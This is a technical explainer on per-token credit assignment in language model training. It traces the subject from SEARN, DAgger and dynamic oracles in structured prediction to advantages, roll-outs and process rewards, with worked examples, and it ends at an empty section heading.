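# Per-token credit assignment in language generation, from learning to search to token-level and process rewards

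## What is credit assignment when the output is a sequence of tokens?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each of many decisions contributed to a result that arrives only at the end. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. When a chess player resigns on move forty, one bad move may have lost the game while most of the others were sound, but all forty moves share a single result, the loss.

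Credit assignment is especially hard when a language model writes text, because the model produces a response one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, but the feedback applies to the whole response. The answer to a maths problem is marked right or wrong, for example, or a reader prefers one summary to another. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts a typical response at about 500 tokens for a grade-school maths problem and at 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. If the answer is wrong, the feedback doesn't identify which of those tokens were responsible.

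Much current training does not try to identify which tokens made a response succeed or fail. According to Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, current methods for training models on problems with checkable answers give every token in a response the same reward, based on the outcome. A correct lemma therefore receives the same penalty as the arithmetic error two lines later that made the solution wrong. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, point out that algorithms that treat all tokens equally often perform strongly, although reinforcement learning theory considers accurate credit critical. They also estimated how much each step of a model's solutions to competition problems changed its chance of reaching the right answer, and found that most steps hardly changed it.

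Researchers faced this problem before large language models, in structured prediction, the task of predicting an output made of many dependent parts, such as the part-of-speech tags of a sentence, a parse tree or a translation. Credit assignment is sometimes easy in these tasks. *Incremental structured prediction*, a set of Cambridge lecture slides by Vlachos and Mishra, gives the example of a tagger whose loss is the number of wrong tags, so each tag can be scored on its own. It contrasts this with a translation system scored by BLEU, which measures the overlap of word sequences with a human translation and does not break down into a score for each word. For such cases, researchers developed "learning to search" methods between about 2005 and 2015. These methods complete the partial output, score the finished output, and use that score to evaluate the decision being tested. SEARN was an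 early example. Later work on language models uses closely related calculations under other names, so comparing the methods requires one set of definitions.

### Generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes tasks of this kind as Markov decision processes. Such a process has states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a reward. For text the description is short. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give a version of it that amounts to the following, with $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the response:

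$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (s_t, a_t).$$

The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens so far. The action is the next token, and the transition appends it to the prefix. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009), the SEARN paper, used the same kind of state, an input together with the part of the output chosen so far. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each next token at each prefix, so a language model is a policy. The learner is the policy being trained.

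Text generation is very convenient compared with most decision processes. Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, identify two properties that distinguish it from tasks such as robot control. First, transitions are deterministic and known, so nobody has to learn what appending a word will do. Second, a policy can restart from any prefix, whereas a robot cannot return to an earlier state at will. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that Gym, a common toolkit for reinforcement learning, permits resets only to the initial state. To restart text generation, one feeds the partial response back into the model. Vlachos and Mishra call the setting "degenerate" reinforcement learning because it has no environment dynamics.

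Zhang observes that feeding text back does not restore the decoder's exact internal state, such as its cached computations and random sampler, and cites work in which this mismatch added noise to estimates of token credit. The problem is small for text alone but larger for agents that browse the web or run code, because restoring the text does not restore the outside world.

### Value, advantage and cost-to-go

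Let $R$ be the reward for the finished response, say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no reward for any token before the end. Structured prediction usually counts in losses, where smaller is better, and reinforcement learning in rewards, where larger is better. The convention from here on is that larger is better and a loss is a reward with its sign reversed, $\ell = -R$. The central quantities are expectations of $R$ under a stated policy $\pi$:

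$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s, a], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the reward to expect if $\pi$ finishes the response from prefix $s$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the reward to expect if the next token is $a$ and $\pi$ finishes from there. Their difference, the advantage, measures how much better $a$ is than $\pi$'s average choice at that prefix, which means that advantages averaged over $\pi$'s own choices come to zero. Since appending a token is deterministic and the reward comes last, the Q-value of a token is just the value of the longer prefix, and the advantage becomes a change in value:

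$$A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t),$$

with $R$ in place of $V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ once the response is complete. When $R$ is 1 or 0, a token has a positive advantage exactly when it raises the chance of success.

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, use the term cost-to-go for the expected future cost of taking an action and then letting a given policy carry on. In the present convention the cost-to-go is $-Q^\pi(s,a)$. Their paper writes $Q$ for the cost itself, so a low $Q$ is good there and bad in most of the reinforcement learning literature. (If one prefers the error rate $1-R$ as the loss, the cost-to-go is $1-Q^\pi$. The extra 1 is the same for every action and alters no comparison.)

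Measuring a Q-value requires generating a prefix, called the roll-in, and completing the output from there, called the roll-out. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) illustrates both on a small search tree. A roll-in policy takes two steps and reaches a state with three possible actions. A roll-out policy then completes the output after each action, and one of the alternatives has a final loss 0.2 lower than the roll-in policy's own choice.

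Different policies can do the two jobs. One is often a reference policy, available during training, that the learner imitates or uses to complete its prefixes. Papers also call it the expert, oracle, guide, prover or teacher. *SEARNN* (2017) restates SEARN in terms of roll-ins and roll-outs for sequences of tokens. Chang and colleagues, in their 2023 work on guided text generation, describe PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, as the case where the learner does both jobs.

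### A problem with two first steps

Suppose a maths problem allows two first steps, A and B. The learner picks each half the time. What happens afterwards depends on who finishes:

| First step | Learner picks it | Learner then succeeds | Reference policy then succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 100% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 80% |

A could be a clever substitution that leads to a short proof for a solver who knows what to do next, and B could be a long routine calculation. The learner's value at the start is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5$. The learner's advantages are $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$ for A and $0.6 - 0.5 = +0.1$ for B.

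So B is the better step for this learner. Roll-outs by the reference policy give the opposite order, with Q-values of 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B. Both rankings are correct, because each measures the value of a step under a different roll-out policy. Ross and Bagnell describe a similar conflict in driving, where an expert takes a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides. A learner that follows the expert falls off, although it could have managed a longer, safer road.

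Suppose the learner trains on one sampled response that takes B, continues, and gets the answer wrong. When the only reward is at the end, a common single-sample estimate of the advantage, which appears in *TPPO* (2026), is $R - V(s)$. Here that is $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$, so the update makes B less likely. But B had raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, and later tokens lowered it from 0.6 to 0. The correct advantages are therefore $+0.1$ for B and $-0.6$ in total for the later tokens, which add up to $-0.5$. In any response, the advantages sum to $R - V(s_1)$, where $s_1$ is the bare prompt, because the intermediate values cancel. The final reward gives the correct total but no information about how to divide it among the tokens.

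Averaging over many completions corrects the estimate. After B the learner succeeds six times in ten, so the estimate is $+0.5$ with probability 0.6 and $-0.5$ with probability 0.4, and its mean is $+0.1$, the true advantage. But the estimate is so noisy that averaging about a hundred completions after B only reduces the standard error to 0.05, which is still half the size of the advantage.

Sampling completions from every prefix takes a lot of computation. For a 500-token response, ten completions from each prefix come to about 1.25 million generated tokens, if each completed response is also 500 tokens long. Zhang reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The same procedure would need over 2.6 billion tokens for one response of that length. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate values by sampling completions,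 but they give all the tokens in a reasoning step the same advantage.

### Where a signal for each token can come from

A large family of training methods changes the learner's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_t w_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

which makes a token more likely if its weight $w_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes imitation, reinforcement learning and distillation alike as training on weighted pairs of state and action, where the weight may be an advantage estimate, a distillation coefficient or a plain constant. The formula is common property. The methods differ in which prefixes they train on and in where the signal at each prefix comes from, and the signal has three main sources.

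Imitation takes each token's target from a better policy. At each prefix, the learner moves towards what this reference policy would do there, and training doesn't require knowing how the response turns out. In on-policy distillation, for example, a student model generates text and a teacher model's probabilities supply the target at every token. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) matches one form of this with DAgger, an imitation algorithm from 2011, with the teacher as the expert, the student as the learner, and the student's own prefixes as the states the learner visits. Copying the reference policy's choice can hurt if the learner can't follow it with the right later choices. In the two-step problem, a reference policy that makes its own best first choice always takes A. A learner that copied only this choice would succeed 40% of the time, down from 50%. If it also learned to finish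 as the reference policy does, it would reach 100%.

One can instead estimate future success, either by sampling roll-outs or by training a second model to predict how they would end. A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, can serve as this second model. The estimate depends heavily on which policy generates the roll-outs. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, point out that a very strong policy may be able to finish correctly from almost any prefix, so its success rate barely changes from step to step and cannot separate good steps from bad ones. Estimates from the learner's own roll-outs reflect its current abilities, including its weaknesses.

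Division, also known as reward redistribution, splits an existing score among the tokens. If $r_t$ is the share of token $t$, the shares should naturally add up to the score, so $\sum_t r_t = R$, or $\sum_t r_t = R - V(s_1)$ if one first subtracts the learner's value at the start. This requirement is weak. In the failed attempt through B, $R - V(s_1)$ is $-0.5$, and an equal split gives $-0.25$ to the first step and $-0.25$ to everything after it. The sum is correct, but B still gets blamed. A useful division needs further evidence about which tokens mattered.

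### Two meanings of "reference"

The term "reference policy" is confusing in this literature because it has two meanings. For Chang and colleagues, writing on structured prediction in 2015, the reference policy $\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a policy to learn from, typically built from the correct labels in the training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model fitted to human preferences, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ usually means the model before that training. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as a policy the learner should stay close to, and a penalty at every token enforces this. The penalty at each token reflects drift from the reference policy and doesn't measure whether the token helped.

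"Frozen starting model" is a safer name for the model used in RLHF, because "reference policy" here always means the policy that the learner imitates or that completes the learner's prefixes. One network can serve as both. In their 2023 experiments, Chang and colleagues used the same fine-tuned model that ordinary PPO training starts from as their guide, combined with a particular sampling method.

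### Timeline

- 1961: Minsky on credit assignment
- 2002: Conservative Policy Iteration, by Kakade and Langford
- 2009: SEARN, in *Search-based Structured Prediction*
- 2011: DAgger, by Ross and colleagues
- 2014: AggreVaTe, by Ross and Bagnell
- 2015: LOLS, by Chang and colleagues; scheduled sampling, by Bengio and colleagues; MIXER, by Ranzato and colleagues
- 2017: *SEARNN*; AggreVaTeD, by Sun and colleagues; PPO, by Schulman and colleagues
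- 2020: RLHF for summarisation, by Stiennon and colleagues
- 2022: RLHF for instruction following, by Ouyang and colleagues; process feedback for maths, by Uesato and colleagues
- 2023: process reward models from human step labels, by Lightman and colleagues; on-policy distillation, by Agarwal and colleagues; reinforcement learning with guided feedback, by Chang and colleagues
- 2024: GRPO, by Shao and colleagues; *From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues; VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues; process advantage verifiers, by Setlur and colleagues
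- 2026: reset-based credit assignment, by Samanta and colleagues; *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*; *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*; *TPPO*

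## How did SEARN turn one loss into a cost for every decision?

In the early 2000s, most methods for structured prediction scored each possible output and searched for the one with the highest score. The search is quick if the score depends only on neighbouring parts. For example, dynamic programming finds the best tag sequence for a sentence of $n$ words with $k$ possible tags in time proportional to $nk^2$. That method is no longer that fast if the score links distant words. For most word-based and phrase-based translation models of the period, exact search was NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

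The loss can be awkward too. The usual measure for finding names in a text is the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|y \cap \hat{y}|}{|y| + |\hat{y}|},$$

where $y$ is the set of true names and $\hat{y}$ the set of predicted ones. Suppose a text contains two names. Finding the first raises the score from 0 to 0.67, and finding the second raises it from 0.67 to 1. A correct decision is therefore worth 0.67 or 0.33 depending on the rest of the output, and no fixed score per word reproduces this. Counting wrong tags instead is simple, but where most words are not names, that count often favours a system that finds no names at all over one that finds some and gets others wrong.

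A cheaper approach is to train an ordinary classifier to choose each label from the input and the labels before it. Maximum entropy Markov models work this way. The earlier labels come from the training data during training, so they are always correct, but at test time they come from the classifier itself. *Search-based Structured Prediction* cites a result by Matti Kääriäinen on how badly this can go. There are problems with two possible labels on which a classifier has error rate $\epsilon$ given the true previous label, but makes

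$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

errors on average over a sequence of length $T$ when it runs on its own labels. For long sequences this is close to $T/2$, no better than tossing a coin.

Errors add up to exactly this total when each label records whether the input so far contains an odd or an even number of ones. The label is easy to compute from the previous label and the new digit, but one slip makes the labels wrong until a second slip corrects them. If slips are independent, the label at position $t$ is wrong with probability $(1-(1-2\epsilon)^t)/2$, and summing over all positions gives the formula. At a 1% error rate, a sequence of 100 labels has about 29 wrong ones instead of 1, and a sequence of 500 has more than 225. For a fixed length, the formula goes to zero as $\epsilon$ does, contrary to the paper's claim that the approximation $T/2$ also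 holds for small $\epsilon$. This growth of mistakes is called compounding errors, or exposure bias in text generation.

### Updating at the point of the error

In 2004, Collins and Roark's *Incremental Parsing with the Perceptron Algorithm* trained a parser with the same approximate search it would use after training. The parser reads a sentence from left to right using beam search, keeping only the best-scoring partial parses at each word. Standard perceptron training updates the model's weights only after the parse is finished, moving them towards the features of the correct parse and away from those of the parse the model chose. Collins and Roark's "early update" instead stops parsing and updates the weights as soon as the correct partial parse drops out of the beam, because the finished parse can no longer be right. This greatly improved the parser, although they had no formal justification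 for it. Huang, Fayong and Guo supplied one, a convergence guarantee, in 2012.

LaSO, the method introduced in *Learning as Search Optimization* (Daumé and Marcu, 2005), makes a similar correction but then continues through the sentence. It replaces the failed partial outputs with the correct ones, so one sentence can supply several corrections. On a task that combines part-of-speech tagging with chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases, LaSO with a beam of 10 reached an F-score of 94.4 on the chunks, against 93.1 with early updates and 92.5 with standard perceptron updates. The F-score fell when training and testing used different beam sizes. With a beam of 1 in one and 5 in the other, it dropped from about 94 to 92.8 or 90.5, depending on which was which.

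Both methods identify the step where an error occurs, which is already a kind of credit assignment. But they only test whether a partial output can still lead to the correct one, so a summary with one poor word fails just as a summary full of nonsense does.

### The algorithm

Hal Daumé, John Langford and Daniel Marcu replaced this yes-or-no test with a measured loss. Their algorithm, SEARN (from "search" and "learn"), works with any loss that one can compute on a finished output. Daumé (2009), in *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction*, describes the obstacle as a chicken-and-egg problem. The classifier should learn the best choice at each position given that the same classifier makes all the other choices, before and after. That classifier doesn't exist until training is over. SEARN therefore begins with a policy that already exists and replaces it gradually:

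1. Take an initial policy $\pi$ that uses the correct outputs in the training data, and let the current policy $h$ be $\pi$.
2. Run $h$ on every training input to produce a complete output. Each prefix along the way becomes a training example.
3. At each prefix, try every possible action, let $h$ complete the output, and compute the loss of the result.
4. Subtract the lowest of these losses from all of them. The remainders are the costs of the actions.
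5. Train a classifier $h'$ to choose low-cost actions from features of the prefix.
6. Mix the two policies: at each decision, use $h'$ with probability $\beta$ and the old $h$ otherwise. Return to step 2 with this mixture as $h$.

Training stops once the initial policy $\pi$ makes very few of the decisions. With $\beta = 0.3$, for instance, it makes about 3% of them after ten rounds. The final policy consists of the learned classifiers alone, and at test time it makes one choice after another.

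The initial policy is a reference policy in the sense used here. Ideally it picks the action that leads to the lowest loss still attainable from the current prefix, even if that prefix contains mistakes. If the loss counts wrong tags, the best action is always the correct tag for the next word. Under F1, the best action also depends on the earlier tags. If the learner missed the first word of a name, the initial policy tags the remaining words as outside any name, since a fragment earns no credit. The best action can be easy to compute even when finding the highest-scoring output is intractable, because the policy uses the correct answer rather than the model's scores. Where no simple rule exists, one can search for a good completion and take its first step.

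In the first round, the initial policy generates all the prefixes. With logistic regression as the classifier and the number of wrong tags as the loss, this round is the same as training a maximum entropy Markov model. From the second round on, some prefixes contain the learner's own mistakes, so the next classifier learns what to do after a mistake. This is how SEARN addresses the problem in Kääriäinen's result.

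### What an action costs

In symbols, the cost of action $a$ at prefix $s$ is

$$\ell_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim(s,a,h)}\,[c_{\hat{y}}] \;-\; \min_{a'}\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}\sim(s,a',h)}\,[c_{\hat{y}}].$$

Here $c_{\hat{y}}$ is the loss of the finished output $\hat{y}$, and $\hat{y}\sim(s,a,h)$ means that $h$ completes the output after $a$. In terms of Q-values, the cost is $\max_{a'}Q^h(s,a') - Q^h(s,a)$. It resembles an advantage with the sign reversed, except that it compares $a$ with the best action instead of the policy's average choice. The best action therefore has cost 0, and no cost is negative.

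In the maths problem with two first steps, the reference policy succeeds 100% of the time after A and 80% after B. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, the expected losses in the first round are 0 and 0.2. A is the better action, so its cost is 0 and B's is 0.2. The first classifier therefore learns to prefer A, even though the learner itself succeeds less often after A (40%) than after B (60%).

Later rounds can reverse the preference. Suppose that one more decision completes the solution, and that the learned classifiers make it with probability $p$ and the reference policy makes it otherwise. The expected loss is then $0.6p$ after A and $0.2 + 0.2p$ after B. At $p = 0.3$, the losses are 0.18 and 0.26, so A is still better. Above $p = 0.5$, B is better. At $p = 0.7$, for example, the losses are 0.42 and 0.34, so B costs 0 and A costs 0.08. This assumes that the learner gets no better at finishing.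 If training also taught it how to continue after A, A could stay ahead. As the mixture shifts towards the learned classifiers, the ranking of the steps shifts from the reference policy's towards the learner's.

The mixture makes random choices, so SEARN has to estimate the expected losses. The most accurate way is probably to sample many completions for each action and average their losses. A faster way is to sample one completion per action, using the same random numbers for every action so that chance affects them all alike. A third way is to skip sampling and use the loss that the initial policy would incur from that point, which can often be calculated directly. According to *Search-based Structured Prediction*, this approximation does about as well as sampling on problems where a low loss is possible, and typically beats a single sample, probably because one sample is noisy.

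But the approximation changes the method considerably. In the maths problem, the costs would stay at 0 for A and 0.2 for B no matter how many decisions the learner had taken over. If the loss counts wrong tags, the correct tag always has a cost of 0 and every other tag a cost of 1, so no roll-out is necessary. SEARN then amounts to training on correct tags at prefixes that the learner helped to produce. DAgger took up this idea two years later.

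### The guarantee

Each round can make the current policy worse, because it hands some decisions from a policy with access to the correct answers to a classifier without it. The main theorem limits the total damage. With $\beta = 1/T^3$ and $2T^3\ln T$ rounds, the final policy's expected loss is at most

$$L(\pi) + 2T\,\ell_{\text{avg}}\ln T + \frac{(1+\ln T)\,c_{\max}}{T}.$$

$T$ is the largest number of decisions in any output. $L(\pi)$ is the initial policy's loss, typically zero. The middle term depends on $\ell_{\text{avg}}$, the average cost of the classifiers' choices. The examples for each classifier come from the policy in use when it was trained. In the last term, $c_{\max}$ is the loss of the worst possible output, averaged over inputs.

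The proof, adapted from one for conservative policy iteration, considers how often the new classifier acts while the mixture produces one output. If it never acts, the loss is the same as before. It acts exactly once with probability at most $T\beta$, and then adds its average cost. It acts twice or more with probability at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}T^2\beta^2$, and the proof then assumes the worst possible loss. One round therefore adds at most

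$$T\beta\,\ell_h(h') + \tfrac{1}{2}T^2\beta^2 c_{\max},$$

where $\ell_h(h')$ is the average cost of the new classifier's choices. Over $C/\beta$ rounds the additions come to $CT\ell_{\text{avg}} + \tfrac{1}{2}CT^2\beta\,c_{\max}$. Dropping the initial policy at the end adds at most $Te^{-C}c_{\max}$, since $Te^{-C}$ bounds the chance that it would still have made a decision. Setting $C = 2\ln T$ and $\beta = 1/T^3$ gives the theorem.

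These settings are far too cautious for practical use. A 20-word sentence would need about 48,000 rounds of training, and a 500-token response would need more than 1.5 billion. The settings guard against a new classifier that disagrees with the old policy at every decision. This rarely happens, so Daumé, Langford and Marcu chose $\beta$ and the stopping point by checking performance on held-out data.

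The bound is also loose. For a 20-word sentence with the number of wrong tags as the loss, $c_{\max}$ is 20. An average cost of 0.01 per decision makes the middle term 1.2 and the last term 4.0, so the theorem allows about five wrong tags out of twenty even with a very good classifier. $\ell_{\text{avg}}$ measures final loss, not the share of wrong choices. In the parity problem, an early mistake can make many later labels wrong, and once the learner does the roll-outs, the cost of that mistake includes all of them. The theorem bounds the final loss in terms of these costs, but it doesn't guarantee that low costs are attainable.

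Noisy training labels cause a further problem, which the paper credits to Tong Zhang. The initial policy may be optimal for the labels in the data without being optimal for the task. There may be a safe way of labelling that always gives a small loss but differs from the initial policy's preferred sequence by more than one change. SEARN can overlook it because it tests one change at a time and lets the current policy finish the sequence. The learner's prefixes may also contain too few mistakes during training, because a classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on the examples it was trained on than on new ones. The paper suggests training ten classifiers, each on all but a different tenth of the data, and running each only on the tenth it has not seen.

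### What the experiments found

Daumé, Langford and Marcu tested SEARN on four sequence-labelling tasks: recognising handwritten words, finding names in Spanish text, chunking English sentences, and jointly chunking and tagging English sentences. They compared it with the same classifiers alone and with methods that score whole sequences, such as conditional random fields (CRFs) and max-margin Markov networks. The scores below are F1 for names and chunks, and percentages of correct letters or tags otherwise.

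| Task | Classifier alone | Same classifier with SEARN | Best competing structured method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, small training set | 82.6 (quadratic SVM) | 87.6 | 87.0 (max-margin Markov network) |
| Spanish names, small training set | 93.6 (logistic regression) | 95.9 | 94.9 (CRF) |
| Chunking | 85.4 (logistic regression) | 94.5 | 94.8 (CRF) |
| Chunking and tagging | 90.4 (logistic regression) | 97.0 | 96.5 (CRF) |

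SEARN improved every classifier on every task where the classifier was run both with and without it. The largest gain was about eleven points, for a perceptron on chunking. Its lead over the other structured methods was small, and on chunking it trailed a CRF that used different features. LaSO had already reached 94.4 on the same chunking data with its simpler yes-or-no test. SEARN's clearer practical advantage was scale. It could train on all 8,324 sentences of the Spanish data, which was more than the CRF could reasonably handle, and it scored 98.2 there with logistic regression. The paper recommends caution about these results, since sequence labelling is easy and plain classifiers already do well at it.

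Document summarisation was a harder test. The data, from a 2005 competition, consisted of 50 collections of 25 documents, and each collection had a query and five human summaries. The loss was based on ROUGE-2, which measures the overlap of two-word sequences with the human summaries and can't be split into a separate score for each word. One SEARN system selected whole sentences. Another built compressed sentences word by word, following the grammatical structure of the originals. Computing the best completion of a partial summary was intractable for this second system, so it used an approximation from a beam search with access to the human summaries.

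For 250-word summaries, SEARN's word-by-word system scored 0.0824 and its sentence-selecting system 0.0767, against 0.0725 for the best competition entry. The competitors had no training data from that year's task. Daumé, Langford and Marcu estimated that such data would have raised the best entry to 0.0789, ahead of SEARN's sentence-selecting system but behind its word-by-word system. However, no other learning method was tested with the word-by-word model, so the lead may come from the freedom to compress sentences rather than from SEARN's costs. A search that used the human summaries scored 0.1351 with the same model, so the learned system fell far short of what the model could produce.

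All the sequence-labelling experiments computed the costs from the initial policy's loss, and the summarisation system computed them by searching for the best completion. The results are good evidence that a classifier benefits from training on its own prefixes. The experiments did not test whether roll-outs by the learner give better costs than the reference policy does, which is the part of SEARN most relevant to credit assignment.

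Avoiding those roll-outs saves a lot of computation. With $T$ decisions and $K$ possible actions at each, one round needs $TK$ completions per training example, even with a single sample per action. An average word in the handwriting data has 8 letters, with 26 possibilities for each, so it needs 208 completions, and a training set of 6,000 words needs about 1.25 million per round. These completions are only a few letters long, but scoring every decision in one 500-token response, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, would take 25 million completions, or about 6 billion generated tokens. Most of that computation comes from trying every action, so applying the method to a language model would require testing only a small selection of them.

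## What did DAgger, AggreVaTe and LOLS change?

SEARN uses the same mixture of policies to generate prefixes and to complete outputs. Later algorithms treat these as separate choices. DAgger trains on the learner's own prefixes and doesn't use completions. AggreVaTe uses the reference policy to complete outputs. LOLS uses the reference policy for some completions and the learner for others, so that training can succeed even with a poor reference policy.

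### Training on the learner's own prefixes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The paper appeared at a conference in 2011. In its simplest form the algorithm works like this:

1. Let the reference policy produce outputs for the training inputs. Store every prefix with the action the reference policy chose there, and train a first classifier on these pairs.
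2. Let the classifier produce outputs by itself.
3. At every prefix it visits, ask the reference policy which action it would take. Store the prefix with that answer, whatever the classifier did.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new classifier on the whole pool.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the classifier that does best on held-out data.

The result is a single deterministic classifier, whereas SEARN ends with a random mixture of classifiers in which weak ones from early rounds still make some of the choices.

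Plain imitation stops after step 1. Suppose it produces a classifier with error rate $\epsilon$ on the reference policy's prefixes, and each of $T$ decisions can add up to 1 to the loss. The first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ decisions, with probability at most about $\epsilon$ at each. After it, the classifier may encounter prefixes unlike any in its training data and get every remaining decision wrong, which adds up to $T$ to the loss. The expected extra loss is therefore at most about $T^2\epsilon$. The parity problem comes within a factor of about two of this limit, because Kääriäinen's formula is close to $T(T+1)\epsilon/2$ when slips are rare. At one slip per 10,000 decisions, 100 labels contain about 0.5 wrong ones on average, and 200 labels contain about 2.

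For DAgger, let $\epsilon$ be the error rate on the learner's own prefixes, and let $u$ be the largest extra loss that one wrong action can cause if the reference policy makes all the later decisions. Imagine that the reference policy at first makes all $T$ decisions and then hands them to the learner one at a time, from the first to the last. A handover changes the loss only where the two policies disagree, which happens with average probability $\epsilon$, and then by at most $u$. Once the learner makes every decision, the total extra loss is at most

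$$u\,T\,\epsilon.$$

This bound is linear in $T$ if $u$ stays constant as outputs get longer. When the loss counts wrong tags, $u$ is at most 1. It also stays small in tasks where the reference policy can recover from a mistake within a few steps. But if one mistake can ruin everything after it, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is again $T^2\epsilon$.

The quadratic bound also assumes that losses add up along the output. If the only loss is 1 for a wrong final answer, and the reference policy always succeeds, plain imitation can fail only if it departs from that policy at least once, which has probability at most $T\epsilon$. For the same error rate, DAgger's bound is lower only if later decisions can repair a mistake. In the maths problem with two first steps, for example, choosing B instead of A raises the expected loss by 0.2 rather than 1.

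However, the learner may be unable to achieve a low error rate on its own prefixes. In the parity problem, a classifier whose only inputs are the previous label and the new digit cannot detect that an earlier label was wrong, so training on its own prefixes doesn't help. It would need more of the input.

DAgger pools the data from all rounds because each new batch tests the current classifier on prefixes that it produced but has not yet trained on. Under suitable conditions, retraining on the whole pool is a "no-regret" procedure, meaning that the classifiers' average error on these tests approaches that of the best single classifier for the whole pool. At least one classifier must do as well as the average, and that one has a low error rate on its own prefixes. The proof requires about $T$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with $2T^3\ln T$ for SEARN. It assumes unlimited data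 in each round and a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on two video games. In a racing game, plain imitation didn't improve with more data, because the human expert's laps were all alike and never showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the learner no longer fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, since the expert always jumped well before reaching one. DAgger beat SEARN in this game at every mixing rate they tried.

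The handwriting results were closer. A classifier that read each letter on its own got 82% of letters right. Plain imitation with the previous letter as an added input got 83.6%, and DAgger got 85.5%. SEARN did about as well as DAgger when the new classifier made 80% or 100% of the decisions in each round, but significantly worse when it made 10%. Ross and colleagues suggest that such large updates were safe because the learner's past choices affected only one input, the previous letter. SEARN also used the usual shortcut of computing costs from the reference policy, so the experiment compared ways of updating a policy, not ways of measuring costs.

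### What to do after a mistake

DAgger needs a reference policy that can choose a good next action after any prefix, including prefixes that no correct output contains. Such a policy is trivial to define for tagging, but arc-eager parsers, a common type, had none until Goldberg and Nivre (2012) developed one in *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing*.

Their parser links each word to its head, the word it depends on. It reads from left to right and keeps earlier words on a stack. At each step it can link the top word on the stack to the next word in either direction, discard the top word if it already has a head, or move the next word onto the stack. Earlier training procedures used a "static oracle", which turns the correct tree into one fixed sequence of actions. The oracle's rules are reliable only while the parser follows that sequence.

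In the sentence "He wrote her a letter.", the parser should link "her" to "wrote". If it moves "her" onto the stack without making that link, the link becomes impossible. If the parser then follows the static oracle's rules, "her" stays on the stack without a head. It cannot be discarded, and it blocks "wrote" from the words that follow, so "letter" and the full stop also lose their links to "wrote". The finished tree lacks three correct links. The best continuation links "her" to "letter". This link is wrong, but it causes no further loss because the correct one is already impossible, and it removes "her" from the stack. The finished tree then lacks only one correct link.

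Goldberg and Nivre's "dynamic oracle" finds such continuations. It defines an action's cost as the loss of the best tree reachable after the action, minus the loss of the best tree reachable before it. This equals SEARN's cost with an optimal initial policy, but requires no roll-out, because for this parser one can compute the cost by counting the correct links that the action makes unreachable. Their training procedure only checks whether the cost is zero, and accepts any zero-cost action.

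Training with the dynamic oracle improved accuracy by over 1.2 points on average and by almost 3 points on some datasets. Part of the gain came from accepting several correct sequences of actions instead of one. *Training Deterministic Parsers with Non-Deterministic Oracles* (Goldberg and Nivre, 2013) extended the method to three types of parser. The method applies to parsers that can produce a set of links together whenever they can produce each link individually and the links fit into a valid tree.

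Even with a good oracle, the learner has to make mistakes in training to learn from them. Ballesteros, Goldberg and colleagues (2016), in *Training with Exploration Improves a Greedy Stack LSTM Parser*, found that a neural parser became accurate so early in training that following its top choice produced too few errors. They sampled actions from its predicted probabilities instead, which raised the share of English words with the correct head from 92.08% to 92.66%. Flattening the probabilities, so that unlikely actions came up more often, raised it to 92.73%. With pretrained word vectors, the three figures were 92.78%, 93.15% and 93.56%. They had to switch from the parser they started with because computing a dynamic oracle for it would have made training several times slower.

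### Completing with the reference policy

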